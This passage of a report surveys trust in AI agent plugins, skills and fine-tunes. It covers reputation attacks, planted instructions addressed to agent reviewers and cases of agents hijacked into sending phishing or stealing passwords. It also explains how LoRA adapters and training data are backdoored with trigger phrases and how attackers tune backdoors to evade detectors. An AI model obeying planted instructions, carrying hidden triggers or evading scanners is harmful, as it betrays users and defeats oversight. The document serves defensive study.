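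The standard's specification warns that the raw average is open to Sybil attacks and requires users to choose which reviewers to count. Cheng and Friedman's result favours this asymmetric approach, but it leaves each agent to find trustworthy reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems meant to help with this didn't yet exist. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each funding source. They didn't investigate whether anyone had lost money because of a faked score.

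A score also doesn't show how much an agent should risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an agent could lose any amount if it decides whether to pay based directly on a global score. The paper proposes a limit much like Advogato's, but for payments. Honest agents extend a limited capacity to each part of the network, and creating more fake accounts there can't increase it. If honest agents had together extended $50 of credit to an attacker's group, the group could take at most $50, however many members it invented.

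### When agents do the vouching

The research on reputation mostly assumes that members are people, or at least separate computers, with separate judgement. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, consider what happens when they are agents built on language models. They compare six grounds for trust:

| Ground for trust | What an agent relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential or vouch that someone has signed | The signer may be careless or slow to withdraw it |
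| Claim | The other agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | It is costly, and many tasks are hard to verify |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Ratings and past behaviour | Fake accounts and collusion can distort it |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | It may make the agent less useful, and limits can fail |

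Hu and Rong conclude that no single method is enough. They would require proof or a stake for actions with serious consequences, and use credentials and reputation mainly to find and identify other agents. They base their comparison on earlier research and protocol designs rather than an experiment, but later measurements of ERC-8004 support their doubts about reputation. Proof may be less useful for skills than for calculations, because no one can write a complete formal test of whether a set of instructions is harmless.

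They also point out that a language model with an excellent record can still be manipulated by the next text it reads. An agent that vouches for components has to read what strangers wrote, and some of them will address it directly. The agent-hardening skill's author, for example, wrote a note telling reviewers to override any warning.

Copying makes this worse. An attacker who wants three people to vouch for a skill has to fool each of them, but a single sentence may fool three copies of the same model. Suppose each copy misses 10% of malicious skills, and half of those misses come from tricks that work on every copy. Three independent reviewers with the same miss rate would all miss a malicious skill 0.1% of the time, but the three copies would all miss it about 5% of the time. A thousand copies would do hardly any better than three. Models from different companies should share fewer weaknesses,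 but they probably still share some, since they often invent the same skill names.

In Levien and Aiken's terms, it is normally harder to trick many signers than to steal a few keys, because an attacker has to deceive each person separately. With agents, an attacker can repeat one successful deception with almost no effort. An agent that can sign with its owner's key is especially risky, because people who trust the owner will take the agent's mistake for the owner's judgement.

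Agents do have one large advantage over volunteers, because they will read the files. Volunteers never reviewed more than a small part of open-source software, while Holzbauer and colleagues paid about a cent for each repository check. An agent could review an exact version of a skill, record its hash, list what it had tested and publish the result in the style of cargo-vet. Another agent could then repeat the tests instead of trusting the first agent's review, whereas a PGP signature comes with no tests to repeat.

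For such reviews to be useful, software would have to count them by the person or company responsible and by the underlying model, not by the number of agents. Ten thousand agents belonging to one company would then share one vote. Someone would still have to establish which company each agent belongs to, and doing that for strangers requires the central authority that Douceur thought unavoidable. Users can avoid relying on one by starting from people and organisations they already know, such as an employer or the maintainers of a project they depend on. That covers far fewer components than a global score would, but an attacker can't gain trust just by creating more accounts.

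## Does origin matter more for fine-tunes, which cannot be read?

Agents can review a skill by reading it, but a fine-tune is a file of numbers, so the people and agents deciding whether to load one have to rely more on its origin or on tests. A publisher's honesty is also less reassuring than it is for a skill, because the publisher can't read the numbers either.

### What an adapter contains

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to some of the base model's weight matrices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the full formula, which also scales that product:

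W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

W₀ is the base model's matrix, the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. For example, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained rank-16 adapters for a model called Qwen 2.5 7B. One of that model's square matrices has these sizes:

| Part | Rows × columns | Numbers |
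|---|---|---|
| W₀, in the base model | 3,584 × 3,584 | 12,845,056 |
| B, in the adapter | 3,584 × 16 | 57,344 |
| A, in the adapter | 16 × 3,584 | 57,344 |
| BA, the correction | 3,584 × 3,584 | 12,845,056 |

For this matrix, the adapter holds less than 1% as many numbers as the base model, but the product of the adapter's smaller matrices can change all 12.8 million numbers in the original. Each of Lelle's adapters modified 196 matrices.

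A single number in B or A means nothing by itself. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A would leave BA the same, so the model would behave exactly as before. The effect of BA also depends on the user's text and on all the other matrices. In practice, people find out what an adapter does by running it, and they can test only the inputs they think of.

An adapter can do harm in two ways. The file may run code when a program loads it, or the weights may make the model misbehave.

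### Files that run code when they load

Many older models are saved in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so just loading a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code. Safetensors, a newer format, stores a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to run.

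Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) covers 10,023 popular, recently created repositories on Hugging Face, and 929 of them contained a total of 9,544 pickle files. Hugging Face's own scanner had checked 8,859 of those files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 (about one in 420) "unsafe". An "unsafe" label doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. The sample also leaves out unpopular repositories, and an attacker's new upload would start as one of those.

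Publishers who switch to safetensors often keep the old pickle file next to the new one. According to *PickleBall* (2025), repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, so many users depend on their software to load the safetensors file.

Origin hardly matters for the danger from pickle files, because an agent can refuse them from everyone. An exception for well-known publishers would help an attacker who had stolen one of their accounts. Converting an old model to safetensors takes some work, and *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) recommends checking that the converted model performs as well as the original. But a safetensors file can still contain a harmful model.

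### Backdoors in shared adapters

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Lelle built one into an adapter that was supposed to improve security. The adapter turned a small Qwen model into a filter that labels each prompt as harmless or as an attempt to hijack an AI model.

Lelle trained a filter on 546 ordinary examples plus copies of 25 attacks, each beginning with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labeled "harmless". The filter then let through every test attack that began with the phrase. It was right on 95.7% of ordinary prompts, the same as a filter trained without the 25 examples, so a company that tested it in the usual way would have noticed nothing. The larger 7B model needed only 15 poisoned examples to let through 96% of attacks that began with the phrase.

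An attacker still has to persuade people to download the adapter. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, showed how to do this by adding a backdoor to other people's useful adapters. They trained one adapter that contained only a backdoor, then merged it with adapters that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better at useful tasks. Merging combines the adapters' weights and needs no further training. The backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, insult the user or refuse to help.

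When both adapters changed the same matrices, the backdoor worked only 55% of the time on average. When the researchers confined the backdoor to the model's feed-forward layers, it worked 96% of the time. The average score on commonsense questions fell from 87.5 to 84.8, which few users would notice. The score on a programming test fell further, from 43.7 to 34.9. The attack was also less reliable on a Mistral model. But an attacker can reuse one backdoor adapter with any number of useful ones, and preparing better training data for it cost the researchers less than $1.

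In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for harmful and useful behaviour together and report better results on both than earlier attacks achieved. An adapter that does its advertised job well may therefore still have a backdoor.

Users also merge adapters and models, and some backdoors survive merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier attacks of this kind on image classifiers and language models. It also describes MergeBackdoor, in which several models are harmless separately but have a backdoor once merged. The attacker has to control all the models, which limits the danger. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes a related attack that uses merging to remove a model's safeguards. Anyone who merges components should therefore test the merged model, even if each part has passed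 its own tests.

The researchers built all these backdoors themselves. Their results show what an attacker could do, but there is no count of backdoored adapters comparable to ESET's count of malicious skills.

### Backdoors the publisher doesn't know about

Attackers don't have to publish a model if they can get text into somebody else's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

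Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents weren't enough for any of them. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a very large amount of text for a large model.

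The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, when Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. In another experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, so some backdoors may fade as other people train a model further. Anthropic cautions that the main result covers a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that nobody knows whether it holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

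A publisher who collects training examples from the web or from contractors could therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it. To judge that risk, a user needs to know where the data came from and who checked it, which a publisher's name doesn't show.

### Harm with no attacker at all

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which this happened to a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on school maths problems. Examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the effect in several model families and with LoRA. This is probably because safety training depends on a small part of what the weights can express, and training for another task overwrites some of it.

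Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a model's safeguards, even when the training data is harmless. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the share of attempts that got past a model's safeguards rose from below 10% to as much as 87% after training on harmless recordings. The researchers had selected the recordings most likely to cause this, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably do less damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites research in which training on one narrow task made a model misbehave on others.

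It is unclear how many public fine-tunes have this problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measures safety loss in two groups of Hugging Face models, one of nine and one of five. The researchers chose the models by hand and included some that their publishers had made unsafe on purpose, so the results can't show how common the problem is across the site.

Most of this research measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. An agent's owner may care more about whether it obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page or skill. A fine-tune could do badly on one test and well on the other, so it makes sense to run both tests on the base model and the fine-tune and compare the results.

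A model can also pick up traits from data that has no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that liked owls produce sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student began to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The effect appeared when both were copies of the same model, such as GPT-4.1. Nature Asia notes that most of the traits were simple, such as a favourite animal.

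Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. This rose to 50.4% after the model was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, but only when the system prompt was the same as during training. With an empty system prompt, it was 12.9%. The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead.

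That is less reassuring for people who download adapters. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that more than 90% of the adapters shared for four popular models used LoRA. A tester could easily miss a trait that appears under only one system prompt, and an honest publisher who read every line of the training data would have seen only numbers. It would help if publishers named any model that had generated their data, so that users could consider that model's faults too.

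### Checking a model's claimed ancestry

Users can sometimes check which base model a fine-tune came from. For an adapter this is easy, because the user downloads the base model separately and can compare its hash with the official one. For a complete model, the user can subtract the claimed parent's weights from the model's own. If the claim is true, the differences should be small, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. An unrelated model's weights would differ much more, and its matrices might not be the same size.

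If the model runs on someone else's computer, the user can see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only those answers. The tester gives the same prompts to the model, its claimed parent and several unrelated models. If the model's answers are clearly closer to the parent's than to the others', it is probably a descendant. In the paper's experiments, the test was fairly accurate on existing open models, though a determined publisher might be able to disguise the resemblance with more training.

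A user could use this check to catch a publisher who lied about the base model, but every backdoored adapter described above would pass, because each one does belong to the base model its publisher names.

### How well can tests find a backdoor?

Several teams have built backdoor detectors, and most report impressive results on backdoors that they or other researchers made. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that lets a model generate text freely. The model may repeat pieces of its poisoned training data, and the scanner tests those pieces as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged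 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

The method also depends on the model repeating the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger.

Other detectors look for statistical patterns in the weights, so they can check an adapter without running it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 statistics for each adapter, such as how much of the correction lies in a single direction. Its classifier was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, and it made no mistakes on 100 new adapters per family. But the new adapters used the same two triggers as the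 training set. The statistics also cover only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, while the best attacks in *LoRATK* rely mainly on the feed-forward layers.

Lelle's results suggest that a check that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. One statistic perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a model with 7 billion, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A behavioural test worked on both models. It put various phrases in front of prompts and looked for sudden changes in the answers. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters for the smaller model. It did worse with a different trigger, and the team had only four clean adapters to check for false alarms.

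Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and recovered part of the trigger. The method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, then compares this with ordinary fine-tunes. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest among 49,152 candidates. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then trained two more backdoors to keep that score low, as an attacker might. The method failed on both, and the backdoors still worked every time.

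*TokenScanner* (2026) reports a high detection rate for backdoors in image-generation adapters, but also many false alarms. If 1% of adapters had backdoors (an invented figure), only about one in twelve flagged adapters would have one.

| Detector | Backdoors caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
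| Lelle's behaviour test, with no phrase like the trigger | 83–87% | 0 of 4 |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Khilar, attacker trained against the test | 0 of 2 | Not applicable |
| *TokenScanner*, image adapters | 96.6% | 11% |

At Microsoft's rates, a clean scan would cut the odds of a backdoor about eightfold, nearly as much as the imagined badge that cut the odds of a malicious skill tenfold. This estimate holds only if real attackers build the kind of backdoor the scanner was designed to find. But attackers can run a public detector on their own adapter and keep adjusting the adapter until it passes.

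Better detectors may not fully solve this. Khilar cites proofs that, for some types of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Backdoors from training on poisoned data may be easier to find, and one researcher has argued that testers with access to the weights can always reconstruct such backdoors.

Origin matters more for a fine-tune than for a skill because the other ways to check a fine-tune are weaker. The useful facts about origin are which base model the publisher used, what data they trained on, which models generated that data and what tests they ran. A signature made with OpenSSF Model Signing can tie those statements to the exact file, and loading the file by its hash avoids the problem of reused model names. But users still have to take the publisher's word for most of these facts. Adapters take little compute to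 train, so people with suitable data can also make their own instead of relying on a stranger's.

### Does the country of origin matter?

Some governments and companies judge models by their country of origin, and Chinese models get the most attention. The main US evidence is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

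Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When a common jailbreak was used, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

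The hijacking result matters most for agents that load components from strangers, because a model that is easier to hijack makes every malicious skill more dangerous. NIST repeated the finding in a 2026 post about agent hijacking. NIST also evaluated DeepSeek V4 that year and estimated that China's best models were about eight months behind America's in capability, but that comparison doesn't measure security.

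The US government also had a political interest in the result. The evaluation carried out part of President Trump's AI plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Political framing alone is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 94% against 8%. But the study compared one Chinese company with two American ones, so it is much better evidence about DeepSeek than about Chinese models in general. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that NIST's researchers warned that the findings depended on their test setup. NIST does not list a hidden backdoor among its main findings.

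*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the *LoRATK* attack on two small models and tests them with 99 attempts to get past their safeguards. Before the attack, Qwen-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 98–99% of the attempts, while Llama-3B, from the American company Meta, refused at most 2%. After the researchers merged a backdoor adapter into Qwen, it refused only 9–10%. This shows that two versions of a model from the same country can differ greatly, and that one adapter can matter more than the country of the base model. One test of two small models doesn't show that Chinese models are safer.

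Many fine-tunes don't have a single country of origin. Daily Security Review reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites now outnumber those from the major US providers combined. If an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model on data generated by a third company's model, a rule based only on the publisher's country or only on the base model's would miss part of the result's origin. An ancestry test can at least identify the base model.

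For anything that users can measure, such as resistance to hijacking, a test of the exact model with its adapter loaded is better evidence than the model's country of origin. Country deserves more weight where tests are weak. A government could press a developer to add a backdoor that scanners would miss, and an agency with state secrets might reject foreign models because of that risk, even without evidence of a particular backdoor. Where the model runs matters too. Using a Chinese developer's online service gives prompts to a company that has to obey Chinese law, but people who download the model and run it on their own computers don't have to send any data to China.

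## What do AI companies and marketplaces trust by default today?

Most people who load a skill or a fine-tune use their agent's or marketplace's default rules for how much its origin should count. Several large companies agreed on a common plugin format in August 2026, but they left these rules out of it.

### A shared format, with trust left to each client

Vercel proposed the Agent Plugins 1.0 standard and developed it with Amazon, Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and the maker of Cursor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*. They published it on 6 August, and Google joined the maintainers that day. Anthropic created skills and the Model Context Protocol but isn't a maintainer, and Claude Code keeps its own plugin format.

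The standard specifies the layout of a plugin's folder so that any client that supports the format can find its contents. A file called plugin.json names the plugin, skills go in one subfolder, and mcp.json lists the tool servers. The standard leaves installation, permissions, isolation, signatures and provenance to the client.

A plugin can name its author, but the Agent Plugins specification requires only that the name, email and web address be text. Clients aren't allowed to reject a plugin because the author's email isn't a real address, so a stranger could list "OpenAI" as the author of a valid plugin. The specification also requires a plugin's own files to stay inside its folder, but this doesn't limit what a program in the plugin can access once it runs.

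Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) defend the narrow scope on behalf of Google in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*. They argue that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users, so each needs its own approach to installation and approval. API Evangelist notes that the project does list signatures, provenance and a registry as future work.

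Dax Raad, who builds developer tools, called the result "a thin standard" and expects the useful parts to end up in each client's private extensions. Blake Crosley's *Agent Plugins 1.0* objects that a malicious plugin can now spread to six clients without any changes. That is true, but attackers already had much of this reach, because a skill was a plain folder that most agents could read. The missing signature probably matters more. If all the clients had agreed on one, a publisher could have signed a plugin once and users could have checked it anywhere. Now a publisher who signs a plugin can't count on any client to check the signature.

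### Claude Code

As of December 2026, developers submit plugins to Anthropic's directory from a GitHub repository. Anthropic asks GitHub whether the developer's account can push changes to that repository. This check shows whether the developer controls the repository, but not who the developer is.

Anthropic then scans each version for security problems, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. For some findings, Anthropic holds the version until a reviewer has read it. By default, a reviewer also has to publish every version that passes, although Anthropic can let a plugin's later versions go live automatically. If a version fails the scan, all later versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

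This is much more than Kapner described in August, when he wrote for Red Hat that Claude Code's marketplace had no centralised vetting. His complaint still applies to marketplaces that other people run. A user can add one with a single command, and Anthropic's directory review doesn't cover its plugins.

Claude Code protects Anthropic's name but not other people's. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Claude Code refuses outside marketplaces with names such as "anthropic-plugins" or "official-claude-plugins", and checks again whenever it loads a marketplace. But if a user adds a marketplace with the same name as an earlier one, the new one replaces the old. If an employer's marketplace is called "company-tools", a stranger could replace it by persuading an employee to add another with that name.

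Automatic updates are on for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and for those a user adds through claude.ai. They are off for Anthropic's community marketplace and other third-party marketplaces. Trent's warning that Claude Code updates plugins automatically is therefore correct only for some sources, mostly those Anthropic controls most. There is no set waiting period, but having a person publish each version probably adds a short delay.

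### ChatGPT, Codex and GitHub Copilot

OpenAI has asked for stronger proof of identity. When it opened ChatGPT's app directory to outside developers in December 2025, it required them to verify themselves as a person or a business and publish under that name. It reviewed each app and then locked its tools' names and descriptions, so developers had to resubmit the app to change them. The lock doesn't stop developers from changing what the app's server does. Submissions now go through a plugins page on OpenAI's developer platform, according to Alpic, a company that helps developers submit apps.

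Codex can load plugins from the project folder, the user's own folder, a company catalogue or a remote one. Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Plugins 1.0* reports that when two plugins have the same name, Codex gives the project folder first priority and the remote catalogue last. If so, someone who can add files to a shared project could replace a reviewed plugin by giving their own plugin the same name. Vaughan's sample settings have automatic updates turned off, but Trent says that Codex updates plugins by default, so the setting is worth checking on each machine.

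GitHub Copilot and VS Code come with a plugin marketplace, Awesome Copilot, already switched on. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* recommends it as a place to find plugins. The marketplace is a public repository, and anyone can propose additions. In early 2026 its README included a warning that GitHub didn't verify or endorse the contents. A new user could easily assume that GitHub did, because GitHub made the marketplace available by default.

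VS Code uses trust on first use for tool servers. It asks the user to confirm that they trust a server before starting it for the first time.

### The open registries

The MCP Registry is a public list of tool servers run by the protocol's maintainers. It holds only descriptions, while the programs are on npm, PyPI or the operator's computer. To publish under a name beginning with "io.github.alice", a developer has to log in to GitHub as Alice. To use "com.example", they have to prove that they control example.com. The registry also checks that each package contains the name of the server it's listed under, so a stranger can't list someone else's package as their own. It doesn't scan the code, because its maintainers expect package registries and other marketplaces to do that.

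By contrast, Anthropic's directory of connectors, which are mostly remote tool servers for Claude, scans servers but doesn't require proof of domain ownership. A user who wants both checks has to look up a server in both places.

On Hugging Face, anyone with an account can publish a model. The site scans files for malware and unsafe pickle code, but a flagged file usually stays available with a warning. Hugging Face's main software library fetches the publisher's latest version of a model unless the developer names a specific commit.

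ClawHub, unlike the MCP Registry, puts most of its effort into examining skills rather than publishers.

### Company allowlists and private catalogues

By default, employees can add any marketplace to Claude Code. A company can restrict them to an allowlist of permitted marketplaces with the strictKnownMarketplaces setting, and an empty list blocks every marketplace. GitHub (2026) introduced the same setting in Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code as a preview in June.

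The same allowlist works differently in different Anthropic products. In Claude Code, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, it applies to every installation and update, so an unlisted marketplace that someone added earlier stops working. In the Claude apps, it applies only when someone adds a marketplace. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* warns that marketplaces added before the list was set stay until someone removes them, so an administrator who wrote an allowlist after an attack could leave the attacker's marketplace in place. The list also doesn't cover plugin files that employees upload, which have a separate setting.

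GitHub lets administrators install or block specific plugins and approve tool servers by web address, command or name. Approval by name is the weakest, because someone can swap the command behind an approved name, as Cursor's MCPoison flaw showed. Codex administrators can block a swapped command by requiring both the name and the command or address to match.

Companies can also run a private catalogue. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the administrator decides whether each plugin is unavailable, optional, installed by default or required. Enterprise administrators can set this separately for each group of employees. An employee in two groups with different settings gets the more permissive one, so they can still get a plugin that one of their groups hides. Anthropic says groups aren't meant as a security boundary.

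Private catalogues make it easier to know where a plugin came from, but they give attackers a valuable target. A required plugin installs itself on every member's computer and can run hooks there, and the member can't turn it off. If the catalogue follows a company repository, someone who gets a malicious change into that repository could reach the whole company at the next sync. A private catalogue can also point to plugins in public repositories that strangers control. To control what code those plugins contain, the company has to pin them to a reviewed commit or copy their files into its own repository.

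### A place to put evidence of origin

*AI Catalog* is a draft standard for listing skills, tool servers, models and other components. Hou and colleagues describe a proposal to include Agent Plugins as well. An entry needs only an identifier, a name, a type and either an address or the content itself. It can also include a "trust manifest", which records who the publisher is, where the component came from and which audits it has passed. The publisher can sign the manifest.

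Suppose example.com publishes a skill with a signed manifest. The client first checks that the manifest and the catalogue entry give the same identity, and must reject the manifest if they don't. It then gets the publisher's public key from example.com and checks the signature. If the manifest contains a hash of the skill, the client downloads the skill and checks that its hash matches.

All of this is optional, including the hash. Without the hash, the signature protects only the manifest, so someone could replace the skill without changing the signed manifest. An attacker who can edit the catalogue could also remove the manifest, because an entry without one is still valid. A client could catch this by remembering which entries used to have manifests, just as a stored record of provenance would have exposed the malicious Axios release. For a remote tool server, the address usually leads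 to a description, so a matching hash shows only that the description hasn't changed.

The audits a manifest can list may also mislead users. One of the draft's examples is SOC 2, a report by an outside auditor on how a company protects its customers' data. The report is useful evidence about the company, but the auditor won't normally have read the company's skills.

### What governments require

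The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, comes closest of any law to requiring checks on components. Manufacturers that build other people's components into a product must take care that those components don't weaken its security, and must keep a list of at least the main ones. These duties begin on 11 December 2027. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours.

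Most skills probably fall outside the Act. It covers commercial activity, so it doesn't apply to a hobbyist who gives a skill away, and according to its preamble, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. A company that built the hobbyist's skill into a paid agent would have to check it, but a user who installed it from a free catalogue would probably get no protection from the Act.

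In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents and proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can access. The project would help a company know which agent is acting in its systems, but not who wrote the skills that the agent loaded. NIST's older guidance on secure software development is more relevant because it advises producers to keep provenance records for the components in each release. That guidance is voluntary, and in January 2026 the White House dropped a general requirement for federal suppliers to attest that they followed such practices. Each agency now decides whether to require this.

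### What the labels promise

The table compares the platforms' defaults.

| Platform | Who may publish, and how does the platform check identity? | What review does a listing get? | What does the label mean? | Do updates install automatically? | What can an administrator restrict? | Trust model in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Directory: developers whose GitHub account can change the repository. Other marketplaces: anyone | Directory: a scan of every version, then a reviewer by default. Others: none from Anthropic | "Anthropic Verified": extra review for quality and safety | Yes for most official marketplaces, no for most others | Marketplaces and plugins | Central authority for the directory, trust on first use for other marketplaces |
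| ChatGPT and Codex | ChatGPT: people and businesses that have verified their identity | ChatGPT: review before listing and when tools change | A listing in ChatGPT means the app passed review | Codex: accounts differ | Apps in ChatGPT, tool servers in Codex | Central authority |
| GitHub Copilot and VS Code | Awesome Copilot: anyone with a GitHub account | Maintainers decide which additions to accept | "Verified publisher" of a VS Code extension: at least six months with a domain and an extension | Copilot's command-line tool has a manual update command | Marketplaces, plugins and tool servers | Central catalogue, trust on first use for tool servers |
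| MCP Registry | Anyone who controls the account or domain in the server's name | Checks of format and ownership | The publisher controls that name | Depends on the client | A company can run its own registry | Central authority for names only |
| Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Malware scans | "Verified" commit: the signature matches a key on the account | Usually, unless the developer pins a commit | On the top plan, which repositories employees can reach | Central authority for account names |
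| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old, as of February 2026 | Repeated automatic scans | A clean result means the scanners found nothing serious | No, the user runs a command | Which skills each agent may load | Central authority for whether a skill is acceptable |

Each of these platforms acts as a central authority for its own catalogue, but their checks vary widely. The MCP Registry checks names, ClawHub scans entries, and Anthropic reviews them. None of the platforms uses a web of trust, and the closest equivalents are stars, likes and download counts.

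The word "verified" has at least three meanings in the table. On Hugging Face, it can mean only that a commit's signature matches a key on the account, and someone who took over the account could add their own key. On a VS Code extension, it means the publisher has controlled a domain for some time. Neither involves a judgement about whether the component is safe, though users may assume it does, as Edelman thought they did with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

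Anthropic promises more with its label, but it also states the label's limits. *Connector verification* says Anthropic staff have reviewed a verified connector for quality and security, while a "Community" connector has passed only automated checks. Anthropic says elsewhere in its documentation that verification isn't a security audit. Its *Browse plugins* page says there are limits to what the company can review, even for plugins with the badge, and tells users to install only from developers they trust.

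A user may never read those warnings, because Claude can suggest connectors during a conversation. Anthropic says every connector in the directory is automatically eligible to be suggested, so Claude can recommend a Community connector that nobody at Anthropic has examined in depth. The label is still there, but a user in the middle of a task may take the suggestion as a sign that the connector is safe.

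## How much should a component be allowed to do on the strength of its origin?

Today's platforms mostly use a component's origin to decide whether to let it in. After that, the component can usually do whatever the agent can. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how a skill that the user approves for one narrow job can take any action available to the agent in every later session. It can edit files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which contain standing instructions that the agent reads at startup. A line added to one of these files can keep influencing the agent in sessions where nobody uses the skill.

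Some researchers think origin should also affect how much a component may do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, proposes four tiers. The lowest lets the agent see only a skill's name and description, the second lets it also read the instructions, and the highest lets the skill act without approval for each action, within limits chosen in advance. Untrusted skills start at the bottom and can move up only after someone verifies their provenance. Even the lowest tier carries some risk, because a stranger could write a description that tricks the agent into promoting the skill.

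*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) bases a skill's level of autonomy on the job it is doing. At the lowest level, the skill only drafts actions. At the second, a person approves each draft. At the third, a person checks a sample afterwards, and at the top level the skill acts freely and leaves a record for later review. A sales agent could assess a potential customer at the top level and negotiate the contract at the lowest, on the same call. Legal commitments and large refunds always need approval, however much the company trusts the skill.

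Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open-source agents in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* and found that any that considered a skill's origin did so only to grant permission. OpenClaw, for example, has a setting that lets any program inside an installed skill run without asking the user.

### What a limit is worth

In the imagined marketplace from earlier, a badge cuts the risk of malice tenfold. To see what limiting access adds, suppose a malicious component would cost a user $50,000 if it had full access to their computer, but at most $500 if it were confined to a single folder (both amounts are invented). The expected loss is the chance that the component is malicious multiplied by the damage it could do.

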